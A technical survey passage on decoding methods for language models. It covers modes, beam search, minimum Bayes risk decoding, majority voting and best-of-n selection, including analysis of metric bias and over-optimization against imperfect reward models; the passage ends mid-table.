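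Suppose a prompt has N good answers, all equally probable, but a fraction ε of the training examples contain one of M bad answers instead. A model that has learned this distribution perfectly gives each good answer a probability of (1 − ε)/N and each bad one ε/M. The bad answers are more probable individually when

ε > 1 / (1 + N/M)

If a short sentence has 20 good translations and 10 bad ones, more than a third of the data would have to be bad for the most probable translation to be a bad one. But a scientific paper might have 2^100 acceptable abstracts, and with 10 bad ones, the share of bad data needed falls to about 8 × 10^−30. If one training example in a trillion were bad, the most probable abstract would be a bad one, though sampling from the model would produce a bad abstract only about once in a trillion draws. Yoshida and colleagues call such bad examples low-entropy noise because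 they take few forms, which makes each form relatively probable.

Other kinds of noise have the opposite effect. Yoshida and colleagues also imagine a collection of 100-word stories in which each word has a one-in-ten chance of being misspelled. Samples from a perfect model would average ten misspellings, and only about one in 38,000 would have none. But the mode would have none, because each word is more likely to be spelled correctly than not.

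Real training data does contain low-entropy noise. In his doctoral thesis, *Making the Most of your Model* (2023), Yoshida examined Europarl, a widely used collection of translated European Parliament proceedings. About 0.39% of its German sentences are paired with an empty English text. At that rate, if a sentence has more than about 256 equally good translations, the empty text is more probable than any one of them.

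Shi and colleagues deleted the empty pairs, yet about half of their German and English translations still came out empty. Yoshida replies that truncated translations are harder to remove, such as a Europarl sentence translated only as "And". A model trained on texts that stop too early at many points might reasonably give some probability to stopping at the very start. That is plausible, but it means the model has extrapolated beyond its data, so the fault lies partly in the model.

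### Exact modes of LLaMA-7B

Yoshida and colleagues also reduced the memory needed for exact search, which let them find the modes of LLaMA-7B, a general-purpose language model with 7 billion parameters. They used 1,000 prompts to compare it with Alpaca and Guanaco, two versions trained further on instructions and conversations.

| Model | Prompts with an empty mode | Average probability of an empty answer |
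|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 70.7% | 1 in 9,000 |
| Alpaca | 16% | 1 in 56,000 |
| Guanaco | 7.7% | 1 in 400,000 |

The averages are geometric means. Some of the other modes were bad in different ways. Alpaca's mode was the placeholder "<nooutput>" for 46 prompts, Guanaco's was often a piece of the prompt, and LLaMA's often repeated the prompt.

The pattern fits the noise argument fairly well. LLaMA's non-empty modes were mostly answers to factual questions with a single correct answer, whereas open-ended requests tended to have empty modes. In a Chinese-to-English translation model, the mode was empty more often for longer sentences, even though the probability of an empty translation fell with length. The probability of each good translation fell faster because longer sentences have more acceptable wordings.

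Noise in the training data doesn't explain every case. Yoshida and colleagues trained a small model to finish short stories and found that the most probable ending was empty for 28.7% of them, although the stories were fairly clean. They attribute this to model error, probably left over from the model's earlier training.

They then searched for the most probable text of a fixed length, which ruled out empty outputs. For a Chinese headline about a bombing in Thailand, the translation model's mode was empty, but its most probable 12-token translation was "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people." Nearly all such texts were fluent and relevant when the length allowed a complete sentence. The search was too slow for lengths above 12 tokens, so this might not hold for longer texts.

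### Wider beams on newer models

Research on newer and larger models has relied on approximate search. In *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) tested beam search on eight open models with 7 to 235 billion parameters, using competition mathematics and difficult science questions. Wider beams either made no difference or lowered accuracy. For the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, accuracy dropped sharply once the beam held more than two texts.

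The cause could be the search procedure or the quantity it maximizes. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) separates the two by running the same beam search with different scores. When the model's own probabilities ranked the partial texts, a beam of four left one model's accuracy unchanged and lowered that of the other two by 5.4 and 3.9 percentage points. When a reward model ranked them, all three models improved, by 3.4 to 8.9 points. The search procedure evidently worked well enough when it had a better score to maximize.

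In *When are likely answers right?*, Zenn and Geiping (2026) compared eight decoding methods on six benchmarks. Across different questions, answers with higher probabilities were usually correct more often, at least for models trained beyond the basic next-token stage. But adjusting a decoder to find more probable answers lowered accuracy about as often as it raised it, and among several answers to the same question, probability was a poor guide to which was correct. The pattern across questions probably reflects difficulty, since easy questions tend to get answers that are both probable and correct. A decoder can't use that pattern because it chooses among answers to one question. The beam searches kept at most three candidate texts at a time, so these results are little evidence about the single most probable text.

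According to the survey *Beyond Tokens* (2026), beam search still works well for translation and summarization, where the length of a good output is fairly predictable, but does worse in dialogue and storytelling, where it tends to produce repetitive text.

### Does a model want its most probable text?

The text a model rates most probable, called the mode, can be a bad answer. For most of the sentences given to Stahlberg and Byrne's translation model, the mode was an empty translation. Sampling a text other than the mode therefore doesn't necessarily mean missing a better answer.

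The headline about Thailand shows the problem with this. The empty translation had a probability of about 1 in 2,700, and the best 12-token translation about 1 in 15,000. Exact search returns the empty translation because it is the most probable single text, about five times as probable as the 12-token one. But the non-empty texts together are about 2,700 times as probable as the empty one, so plain sampling almost always produces one of them.

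To count as a preference here, an ordering of texts should also predict which ones are selected, and the most probable text predicts very little except the result of exact search. Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, drew 1,000 samples for each sentence from several translation models. In every test set, at least two-thirds of the sentences produced no empty translations. For the rest, an average of 1.2 of the 1,000 samples were empty. The samples also matched the lengths of human translations reasonably well, whereas beam search outputs were usually too short.

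One objection is that the fault lies in a badly fitted model, and that a well-trained model's mode might reveal its preferences. There is good evidence of bad fitting. Besides the length-specific end tokens, *Digging Errors in NMT* (Yan, Wu and colleagues, 2021) found that removing label smoothing cut the share of empty modes from 64.7% to 34.9% in an English-to-German model. Adding machine translations of the training sentences cut it to 0.9%.

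I think this reply explains many of the empty texts but doesn't justify the inference. Yan and colleagues also extended exact search to find each model's ten most probable translations, and found that state-of-the-art models ranked them by quality little better than chance. The noise argument shows that a perfectly fitted model can have a bad mode. Even clean data can have an unrepresentative mode, as Yoshida illustrates with a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The most probable sequence of 100 flips is 100 heads, yet about 97% of sequences contain between 50 and 70 heads. A perfect model of the coin would have the same mode, but we wouldn't conclude that its goal was to produce 100 heads.

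Eikema and Aziz call the mode, the single most probable text, "essentially arbitrary" because it holds so little of the probability. That seems too strong, given how good the most probable translations of a fixed length turned out to be. Predicting the output from the ordering of texts by probability is also safer when one text holds most of the probability, as with a factual question that has one short answer, because greedy decoding, exact search and most samples then produce the same text.

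Modern chatbots may be closer to that situation than older models, because further training often makes their answers less varied. When Yoshida asked GPT-4 for a sonnet about language processing 20 times in July 2023, 18 of the poems began with "Upon". He still expects bad modes for open-ended requests if developers make chatbots' answers more varied. If a chatbot were equally likely to write any of 2^100 acceptable sonnets, "I can't" would be the mode unless its probability were below about 2^−100.

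The mode, the most probable text, is the right choice when only a word-for-word match counts. Eikema and Aziz point out that nobody judges translations that way, since a sentence can have many good translations and a close match is often nearly as useful as an exact one.

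## Choosing by expected utility over the model's own samples

Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding gives a text credit for near matches as well as exact ones. It needs a utility function u(h, r), which measures how good a candidate text h would be if the ideal text were r. The decoder outputs the candidate with the highest expected utility:

expected utility of h = sum of p(r) × u(h, r) over all possible texts r

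"Risk" means expected error, so minimizing risk is the same as maximizing expected utility. In translation, u is usually a metric, a program that rates how similar two sentences are. Researchers normally use metrics to grade a system's output against a reference, which is a translation by a person. No reference exists for a new sentence, and nobody can add up all possible texts, so Eikema and Aziz use the model's own samples as references:

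1. Draw S texts by plain sampling.
2. Compute the utility of each text against every text in the sample.
3. Output the text with the highest average.

Using all S samples as both candidates and references takes about S² comparisons. *Theoretical Guarantees for Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, the gap between the result and the best possible one shrinks at a rate of 1/√n, where n is the number of references. Halving the error therefore takes about four times as many references.

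The candidates and the references can be different texts. In *It's MBR All the Way Down*, Bertsch, Xie and colleagues (2023) recommend using references that represent the model's whole distribution and candidates from only its better part. In their experiments, they drew references by plain sampling and candidates at a lower temperature.

### Three answers from one set of probabilities

In the Saturday example, let u be 1 for an exact match and 0 for "Stay home" against either outing. The designer still has to decide how much credit the two outings get for resembling each other:

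| Credit for the other outing | Stay home | Take the train | Take the bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (exact match only) | 0.450 | 0.280 | 0.270 |
| 0.5 | 0.450 | 0.415 | 0.410 |
| 0.8 | 0.450 | 0.496 | 0.494 |
| 1 | 0.450 | 0.550 | 0.550 |

At a credit of 0.8, "Take the train" scores 0.28 + 0.8 × 0.27 = 0.496. It overtakes "Stay home" once the credit passes about 0.63. If only exact matches earn credit, the highest-scoring option is always the mode.

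"Take the bus" can also have the highest expected utility if the credit for choosing the bus when the train is right differs from the credit for the reverse. For example, the bus might also stop at the railway station, so someone who should have taken the train loses little by taking the bus. If choosing the bus when the train is right earns 0.9 and the reverse earns 0.8, the bus has an expected utility of 0.27 + 0.9 × 0.28 = 0.522, and the train still has 0.496.

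In decision theory, a choice under uncertainty combines beliefs about how things are with a utility for each possible result. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding uses the model's probabilities as the beliefs, and the decoder supplies the utility. Changing the utility therefore leaves the network's weights and probabilities the same. *Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2025) traces the method to the principle of maximizing expected utility and notes that somebody has to choose the utility function.

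### Translations and summaries

Eikema and Aziz turned to this rule because their models spread probability so thinly over many translations. When they drew 1,000 translations of each sentence in a Sinhala-to-English test, all 1,000 were different for 87% of the sentences. If one of those 1,000 is empty, counting how often each translation appears can't distinguish it from the other 999. But its expected utility is close to zero because it resembles none of the others.

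The experiment used 30 samples per sentence and METEOR, a similarity metric, as the utility. Averaged over six translation directions, MBR decoding scored 28.8 on METEOR, compared with 28.6 for beam search and 22.4 for a single sample. MBR decoding did best when translating into Nepali and Sinhala, which have little training data, and did worse than beam search when translating between English and German. The comparison favors MBR decoding because METEOR was used both to choose its translations and to score them.

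Bertsch and colleagues found gains in summarizing news articles that don't depend entirely on using one metric twice. With word overlap as the utility, the overlap score rose from 44.0 under greedy decoding to 46.9, and a separate metric based on a neural network rose slightly as well. Length normalization, which rescues exact search from empty texts, lowered the overlap score of MBR decoding from 47.7 to 44.3 in another of their tests. The summaries were already about the right length without it. (The correction also made the utility estimates noisier, which may explain part of the drop.)

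For some tasks, the best output isn't among the samples. If three sampled estimates of a journey time are 20, 20 and 50 minutes and the utility penalizes squared error, the best answer is their average, 30 minutes. *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* (2026) computes the optimal answer this way for tasks with a suitable structure, and reports better results than MBR decoding that has to pick one of the sampled texts.

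### Majority voting

Many users of language models apply a form of MBR decoding without calling it that. In self-consistency, which Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced, the model writes out its reasoning before giving a final answer. The decoder draws several such texts, extracts the final answers and returns the most common one. As Bertsch and colleagues show, this is MBR decoding with a utility of 1 if two final answers match and 0 if they don't. The wording of the reasoning has no effect on the utility, so the vote estimates

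p(answer) = sum of p(reasoning, answer) over all lines of reasoning

and picks the answer for which this sum is largest. If the final answer on Saturday were only "go out" or "stay in", going out would win by 0.55 to 0.45, as in the last row of the table above.

Wang and colleagues drew 40 samples per question. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the 540-billion-parameter model PaLM answered 56.5% correctly with greedy decoding and 74.4% with their method. The other three models they tested also improved on GSM8K, by 3 to 18 percentage points.

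Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the model's probability for the whole text, which gave an accuracy of only 59.9%. Probable texts already turn up more often in the sample, so the weights count probability a second time. A line of reasoning with probability p then contributes roughly p² to its answer, as it would under the power distribution with α = 2. The weights also penalize long reasoning. When they were corrected for length, the weights became nearly equal and accuracy recovered to 74.1%.

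Bertsch and colleagues identify several more methods as forms of MBR decoding. Range voting scores each candidate by its similarity to each sampled text and picks the candidate with the highest total. Some ensemble methods collect outputs from several models and keep the one most similar to the rest, which is MBR decoding with references from a mixture of models. These methods differ in which models' probabilities they use as beliefs and in how they define a match.

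### Sharpening before the vote

Voting adds up the probabilities of several moderately probable texts that lead to the same answer, whereas the power distribution favours the single most probable text. In the Saturday example, squaring the probabilities of whole texts gives "Stay home" 57%, so a vote between going out and staying in would change from "go out" to "stay in".

Sharpening can raise the total probability of correct texts and still make the right answer lose the vote. Suppose three lines of reasoning lead to the right answer, each with probability 0.13, and one leads to a particular wrong answer with probability 0.25. The remaining 0.36 is spread over a huge number of other wrong texts. The right answer leads by 39% to 25%. At α = 2, the total probability of those other texts falls almost to zero. The right answer rises to 45%, but the particular wrong answer rises to 55% and wins.

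*More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* reports this effect in practice. Its experiments drew eight texts per problem from three models with 4 to 9 billion parameters, then compared an ordinary vote with one weighted toward the power distribution at α = 4. The table gives the percentage of problems solved before and after the weighting:

| Test | Nemotron-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | Ministral-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
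| LiveAoPSBench (competition mathematics) | 34.1 → 15.7 | 64.7 → 62.9 | 50.2 → 46.4 |
| PHYSICS (university physics) | 23.9 → 16.9 | 72.9 → 71.0 | 43.2 → 39.3 |
| BigCodeBench (programming) | 24.4 → 22.5 | 36.6 → 38.3 | 33.4 → 34.8 |

Seven of the nine results got worse, by up to 18.5 points. In a representative setting, the typical probability of a correct text rose from 0.433 to 0.464, but the correct answer's lead over the strongest wrong answer fell from 0.132 to −0.072. The other two results, both in programming, improved. Programs need not match exactly, so for these tasks the decoder looked for the response most similar to the others instead of counting identical answers.

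The method may partly explain the size of the drops. The experiments reweighted eight ordinary samples by the cube of their probabilities instead of drawing new texts from the power distribution. These weights can differ enormously for long texts, so a single text probably decided many of the votes. Nemotron's 15.7% in mathematics is below even the 21.5% it got from one ordinary sample. A gentler weighting, based on each text's rank among the eight and levelling off near the top, never scored more than about one point below the plain vote and beat it in five of the nine settings.

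### When the most common answer is wrong

Adding samples makes a vote more likely to pick the model's most probable answer, whether or not that answer is correct. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) calls this limit the modal ceiling. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 40% of the time. With five samples, at least one is right 92% of the time, but the majority is right only 32% of the time. As the number of samples grows, the chance that at least one is right approaches 100%, while the chance that the majority is right approaches zero.

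Voting can raise average accuracy while making answers to many questions less accurate. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that for small models, voting over 64 samples was less accurate than a single sample on most of the hard science problems tested. Neither agreement among a few samples nor the uncertainty of the token predictions could identify those problems in advance. In *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (2026), which also tested small models, voting replaced a correct greedy answer with a wrong one on 3.8% of prompts for Gemma models and about 7.5% for Qwen models.

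Voting relies on wrong answers being scattered, and training a model to reason can make them less scattered. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, collected 74,944 samples while switching a reasoning mode on and off without changing the models' weights. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. The total damage was limited because reasoning also left fewer questions on which a vote could change the result.

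It is hard to improve on a majority vote by overriding it. Across 280 combinations of method, model and test, Althoubi found no way of weighting votes by confidence that reliably beat a plain majority. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) recommends separate counts of the wrong answers an override corrects and the correct answers it replaces with wrong ones. A stronger model's judgement can help a weaker model, but the paper's comparisons don't show that this beats using the stronger model alone.

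### Are the probabilities beliefs?

In MBR decoding, an engineer can replace the utility and the probabilities independently, so the division between them describes the program exactly. It doesn't establish whether the probabilities should be called beliefs.

Philosophers use "credence" for a degree of belief in a proposition, such as "David Fincher directed *Fight Club*". *Are language models rational?* (2024) suggests asking the model whether the proposition is true and taking its probability for the token "yes" as its credence. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024) objects that "sure" and "absolutely" would also affirm the proposition. Even if we add up all the affirmative tokens and all the negative ones, the two totals still fall short of 1, because some probability always goes to irrelevant tokens such as "triangle". Rescaling the totals to sum to 1 leaves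 out "probably" and "unsure", which also express an attitude to the proposition. Rewording the question can also change all the numbers.

The probabilities may also not represent any one point of view. *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (2022) models the training data as written by many speakers with different beliefs, such as a legendary Viking hero and a Reddit user reviewing a coffee maker. The probability of a text is then an average over all the speakers.

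Another difficulty is that answering questions well requires different probabilities from forecasting well. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) gives the example of a biased coin. A model that has learned to give the answer most likely to be correct should say "heads" every time, even if the coin lands heads only 60% of the time. Its probability for "heads" is then close to 1, which is a poor estimate of the chance of heads.

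That error can make a decoder that maximizes expected utility choose the wrong answer. Suppose a correct guess of tails is worth 3 and a correct guess of heads is worth 1. With the coin's true probabilities, tails has an expected utility of 1.2 and heads 0.6. With the model's answer probabilities, heads has an expected utility of 1 and tails has zero. The decoder therefore picks heads, because it treats the model's answer probabilities, which already reflect a choice between heads and tails, as the probabilities of how the coin will land.

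Models trained only to predict text have a different problem, because people don't mention events in proportion to how often they happen. Wagner and Abend cite a finding that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because writers rarely mention that a banana is yellow.

One reply is that MBR decoding requires probabilities for what the ideal text would be, not beliefs about coins or bananas. *Model-Based Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Text Generation* (2023) presents the model's probabilities as a substitute for the unknown distribution of texts that people would write. This works well for translation, where a text that resembles what several translators would write is likely to be good. A forecast of human translations counts as a belief if "belief" means whatever plays the role of a belief in producing the choice.

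The same reply limits what the Saturday result shows. If the model's probabilities are forecasts of the advice people would give, "Take the train" wins because it is the most similar, on average, to that advice. The probabilities and similarity scores may contain no information about whether the person would enjoy the trip. To calculate the expected utility of how Saturday turns out, we would need probabilities for those outcomes.

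Wagner and Abend propose asking the model to state such probabilities in its answer. A model that aims for accuracy can then report 60% for heads without conflict, because 60% is the accurate answer. They concede that stated probabilities are often badly calibrated, meaning that events given a 60% chance don't happen about 60% of the time, but they cite evidence that token probabilities do worse. They think better training could fix this. Token probabilities can also mislead when reasoning is on. In Althoubi's experiments, final answers with higher probabilities were then more likely to be wrong, although they were more likely to be right when reasoning was off.

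The decoder can also change the probabilities that are treated as beliefs. When the two outings count as half alike, "Stay home" wins on Saturday by 0.45 to 0.415. With the same utility, drawing the references at T = 0.5 changes the probabilities to about 40%, 31% and 29%, so "Take the train" wins by 0.455 to 0.40. Someone who saw only the output couldn't tell whether the designer had lowered the temperature or given the outings more credit for being alike.

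*On the attribution of confidence to large language models* accepts plain sampling as a way to avoid distortion, but finds no positive reason yet to think that the frequencies of a model's answers match its credences, if it has any.

### Flaws in the utility

A decoder that searches for texts its metric scores highly will also find texts the metric overrates. *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag, 2024) calls this metric bias and treats it as a form of reward hacking, in which a system raises its measured reward without doing what people wanted.

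Kovacs and colleagues drew 128 translations of each passage from Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro and chose among them with various metrics. One of these was MetricX, a neural network that predicts how bad a translation's errors are. MBR decoding with MetricX cut the average error, as scored by MetricX itself, from 1.58 under greedy decoding to 0.66. The translations it chose also scored better on other neural metrics. But when human raters marked the errors in translations of 400 passages for each of six language pairs, MBR decoding with a single metric was generally no better than greedy decoding. For Chinese to English, MetricX decoding was significantly worse.

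In one of the Chinese passages, a customer calls to ask whether an order has shipped, and the seller replies that it hasn't yet but can go out in the afternoon. MBR decoding with MetricX, and with a second metric, XCOMET-XXL, produced a fluent translation in which the seller doesn't have the item in stock. The human rater gave this translation 11 points for errors and the greedy translation 1, but both metrics rated the MBR translation better.

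Kovacs and colleagues suggest that the method encourages such mistakes. MetricX compares each candidate with the other samples without using the original sentence, so an error that appears in many samples can raise a candidate's score. The mistake then comes from the model's probabilities as well as the utility. Bertsch and colleagues cite work showing that COMET, another neural translation metric, is insensitive to errors in names and numbers, and that using it as the utility makes those errors more common.

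Earlier human evaluations had favoured MBR decoding with a single metric. Kovacs and colleagues think their results may differ because the models have improved. In their view, the older gains came largely from fluency, and newer systems are already fluent, so the loss of accuracy now matters more. Only one person rated each translation in their study, so the exact scores are less reliable.

Their remedy is to combine metrics, which works to the extent that the metrics make different mistakes. The decoder ranks all 128 candidates under each metric and outputs the one with the best average rank. In the human evaluation, the best of these combinations was significantly better than greedy decoding. In the order example, none of the combinations chose the out-of-stock translation, which two other metrics had scored below the greedy one.

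Even a metric that the decoder didn't use can give distorted scores, because metrics often share their mistakes. *Adding Chocolate to Mint* (2025) finds this distortion even in metrics that merely correlate with the one used in decoding, and proposes a statistical correction called MintAdjust. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) reports automatic scores for a major translation competition and warns that its ranking might favour systems that used MBR decoding or similar methods. Human judges decided the official ranking.

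## Best-of-n: what selection by a scorer does to the distribution

MBR decoding scores each candidate by its similarity to the model's other samples. Best-of-n decoding uses a scorer, often a reward model, to rate each of the n samples independently.

Suppose a scorer ranks Saturday's answers by how well they provide cheap travel, with the bus first, the train second and staying home last. With n = 4, the decoder outputs "Take the bus" unless all four draws miss it. Each draw misses with probability 0.73, and 0.73^4 is 0.28, so the answer is the bus 72% of the time, compared with 27% under plain sampling. The decoder outputs "Stay home" only if all four draws produce it, which happens 4% of the time. The answer is the train the remaining 24% of the time.

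With a scorer that ranks "Stay home" highest, the same model gives that answer 91% of the time. That is more than the 72% for the bus because the model gave "Stay home" a higher probability, so the model's probabilities still affect the result at n = 4. They matter less as n grows, until the scorer's ranking determines which text is chosen among all those the model has a realistic chance of producing.

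### How much each text gains

Each text has a rank u between 0 and 1, which is the share of plain samples that score lower. A text at u = 0.9 outscores 90% of them. We assume for now that no two draws tie, which is nearly true when every text is very improbable.

For best-of-n to output a particular text, one of the n draws has to produce it and the other n − 1 all have to rank below it. Any of the n draws could be the one, and each of the others ranks below it with probability u. Therefore

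new probability = base probability × n × u^(n−1)

With n = 4, the top text becomes four times as probable, a text in the middle of the ranking half as probable, and a text at u = 0.1 about 1/250 as probable. Texts above roughly u = 0.63 become more probable, and the rest become less probable. Selection can't make any text more than n times as probable, which limits the harm it can do.

This formula depends only on the ranks of the scores, so doubling or cubing every score would leave the output distribution unchanged. In MBR decoding, by contrast, the sizes of the gaps between utilities also matter.

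The average rank of the output is the integral of u × n × u^(n−1) from 0 to 1, which is n/(n+1). This is also the win rate, the chance that the selected text outscores a fresh plain sample, because each of the n + 1 independent draws is equally likely to score highest and best-of-n selects from n of them.

The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of the factor n × u^(n−1):

KL = ln n + (n − 1) × (average of ln u)

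Under the new distribution, ln u averages −1/n, so

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The table compares this formula with the Saturday example, using the scorer that ranks the bus first:

| n | Win rate, n/(n+1) | KL formula (nats) | Share of "Take the bus" | Actual KL on Saturday (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80% | 0.64 | 72% | 0.57 |
| 10 | 91% | 1.40 | 96% | 1.13 |
| 1000 | 99.9% | 5.91 | almost 100% | 1.31 |

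### Why the KL formula is only an upper bound

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. They arrange the texts along a line of length 1, from lowest score on the left to highest on the right, and give each text a segment as long as its probability. Plain sampling picks one random point on the line and outputs the text whose segment contains it. Best-of-n picks n random points and outputs the text whose segment contains the rightmost one.

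The position of the rightmost point has density n × u^(n−1), so the formula gives its KL divergence exactly. But the decoder outputs a text, and every point within one stretch gives the same text. Merging outcomes never increases KL divergence (the data-processing inequality) and usually reduces it. On Saturday the three stretches are long, so the reduction is large. Once the bus is almost certain, further draws barely change the distribution. The divergence levels off at 1.31 nats, the value for always answering "Take the bus", while the formula's value keeps growing.

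Beirami and colleagues give the example of a fair coin with a scorer that ranks heads above tails. The true divergence never exceeds ln 2 (0.69 nats), however large n is. The win rate never exceeds 75%, because the fresh sample is also heads half the time and a tie counts as half a win.

The formula is accurate when repeated draws of the same text are unlikely. If no text has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For n = 10 and texts no more probable than one in a million, the error is at most 0.00018 nats. The formula is inaccurate for questions with short, predictable answers. Beirami and colleagues found it loose even at an n of about 20 when they asked Google's Gemma 9B model "What is the capital of France?"

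### Close to the best trade for win rate

A decoder could reach the same win rate in other ways, some of which would move the distribution further from the model's than others. Researchers usually want to keep the KL divergence small because this suggests that the model has kept its other abilities.

Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, show that best-of-n gives essentially the best possible trade between the two. They compare it with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Its usual objective, average reward minus β times the KL divergence, is the one that gave the power distribution when the reward was log-probability. For any reward, the optimum is:

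new probability ∝ base probability × exp(reward / β)

The tilted distribution multiplies each output's base probability by a factor proportional to exp(c × reward), for some constant c. Let u be the fraction of the base model's outputs that score lower than a given output. Best-of-n is exactly the tilted distribution for a reward of ln u, since its factor, n × u^(n−1), equals n × exp((n − 1) × ln u). Win rate is the average of u itself, so the best trade-off between win rate and divergence from the base model uses a factor proportional to exp(c × u).

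Best-of-4 has a win rate of 80% and a divergence of 0.636 nats. The minimum divergence for that win rate is 0.617 nats, reached when c is about 4.8, so best-of-4 is only about 0.02 nats above the minimum. Beirami and colleagues analyse a decoder that keeps sampling until a text passes a score threshold. If 40% of texts pass, this decoder also wins 80% of the time, but its divergence is ln(1/0.4), or 0.92 nats. It needs fewer draws, 2.5 on average instead of 4.

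Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, ask when best-of-n matches the tilted distribution for the scorer's raw numbers as well as for its ranks. For single-token outputs, the match is exact only if the scores follow an exponential curve up to some maximum. They prove that as outputs get longer, the divergence between the two distributions, divided by the length, shrinks to zero if the reward is a sum over neighbouring tokens, but n has to grow exponentially with the length. At 0.1 nats per token, a text of 100 tokens would need n = e^10, or about 22,000 draws.

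With short outputs and raw scores, best-of-n can fall well short of the best tradeoff between average reward and KL divergence. Mayrink Verdun, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment*, give an example with three outputs whose probabilities are 0.75, 0.2 and 0.05 and whose rewards are 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. In this example, best-of-n stays visibly below the best tradeoff until n reaches about 50.

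In all these results, the scorer defines which text is better. A win rate of 99.9% means only that the scorer ranks the output above 99.9% of plain samples.

### How an imperfect scorer spoils large n

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied the effects of an imperfect scorer without paying for large amounts of human feedback. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained a second "proxy" reward model on its labels. They then optimized against the proxy, with either best-of-n or reinforcement learning, while tracking the gold score. Too much optimization against the proxy could lower the gold score, a form of reward hacking known as over-optimization. An online summary with the same title adds that reinforcement learning used much more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same amount of optimization. KL divergence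 is therefore a poor way to compare selection pressure across methods.

A simple calculation shows how a scorer can be right almost all the time and still do harm. Let one text in a thousand be worthless but fool the scorer into ranking it at the very top. The scorer ranks all the others correctly, and their true quality equals their rank. The average true quality of the output is then n/(n+1) × 0.999^(n+1):

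| n | Average true quality | Chance of a fooling text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 0.90 | 1% |
| 31 | 0.94 | 3% |
| 100 | 0.89 | 10% |
| 1000 | 0.37 | 63% |

Quality peaks at n = 31 and by n = 1000 has fallen below that of a single plain sample, while the scorer's ratings rise throughout. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item's value.

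They also state a theorem that, as n grows, true quality either keeps moving in one direction or reverses exactly once. They state it for any bounded true reward, which is too general. Suppose texts are bad below the scorer's rank 0.5, good from 0.5 to 0.99, bad from 0.99 to 0.9999, and good above that. If good texts have quality 1 and bad texts have quality 0, average quality is 0.93 at n = 6, about 0.06 at n = 500 and 0.99 at n = 50,000, so it reverses twice. The claim holds if true quality rises to a single peak and then falls as the scorer's rank increases, as in the table above.

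When the average true score has only one peak as n increases, that peak is easy to find. HedgeTune, a program by Khalaf and colleagues, solves for the n at the peak using a set of texts with both proxy and true scores. Users must first obtain the true scores, perhaps from a stronger and more expensive judge.

### Coverage

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) derive limits on how well any decoder can do when it can only draw texts from a model and score them imperfectly. They compare the decoder with a better target distribution. These limits depend on ε, the scorer's root-mean-square error on plain samples from the model, and on coverage, which describes how readily the model produces good texts.

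The coverage coefficient is the average, over the better distribution's outputs, of each text's probability under that distribution divided by its probability under the model. Lower is better. If the better distribution always chooses the bus on Saturday, and the model gives the bus a probability of 0.27, the coefficient is 1/0.27, or 3.7. If the model gives the only good answer a probability of one in a million, the coefficient is a million.

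Leaving out constants and logarithms, and with rewards between 0 and 1, their bound on how far best-of-n falls short is

shortfall ≤ coverage / n + √n × ε

The coverage term shrinks with more draws because a good text is more likely to be among them. The error term grows because best-of-n can make any text up to n times as probable, including those the scorer misjudges, so the average squared error can grow n-fold. In the example with the fooling texts, ε² is about 0.001, so the error term reaches 1 at n = 1000, and quality has collapsed by that point.

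Even with the best n, the shortfall can be as large as ε^(2/3), whereas the best possible method achieves a shortfall proportional to ε. If ε is 0.001, these are 0.01 and 0.001, again ignoring constants. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to best-of-n having only one setting, n, which has to be large enough to find good texts and small enough to avoid bad ones.

### Pessimistic selection

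Huang and colleagues' alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, separates those two jobs. It works as follows:

1. Draw N texts and score them.
2. Find a threshold λ such that the average of (score − λ)/β, counting negative values as zero, equals 1. The setting β controls how cautious the method is.
3. Go through the candidates and accept each with a probability proportional to (score − λ)/β. Output the first one accepted.

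Texts below the threshold never appear, and above it a text's probability rises linearly with its score. The resulting distribution maximizes the average score minus β times the χ² divergence. The divergence averages the squares of the factors by which selection multiplies probabilities, so it penalizes large factors far more than KL divergence does. The method is pessimistic in that it allows for errors in high scores on rare texts. With β fixed, the largest factor stays the same as more texts are drawn, so exposure to the scorer's errors doesn't increase.

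Huang and colleagues tested both decoders on school mathematics (GSM8K), mathematics and chemistry questions from the MMLU exam collection, and competition mathematics (MATH). They drew about 20,000 answers per question and let each decoder use 8,192 of them. The table shows the percentage lift in accuracy over plain sampling for the small model Phi-3-Mini, with best-of-n before the slash and pessimistic selection after it. The columns are four reward models, from 1.4 to 7 billion parameters:

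| Test | OASST, 1.4B | Gemma-RM, 2B | Llama-RM, 3B | ArmoRM, 7B |
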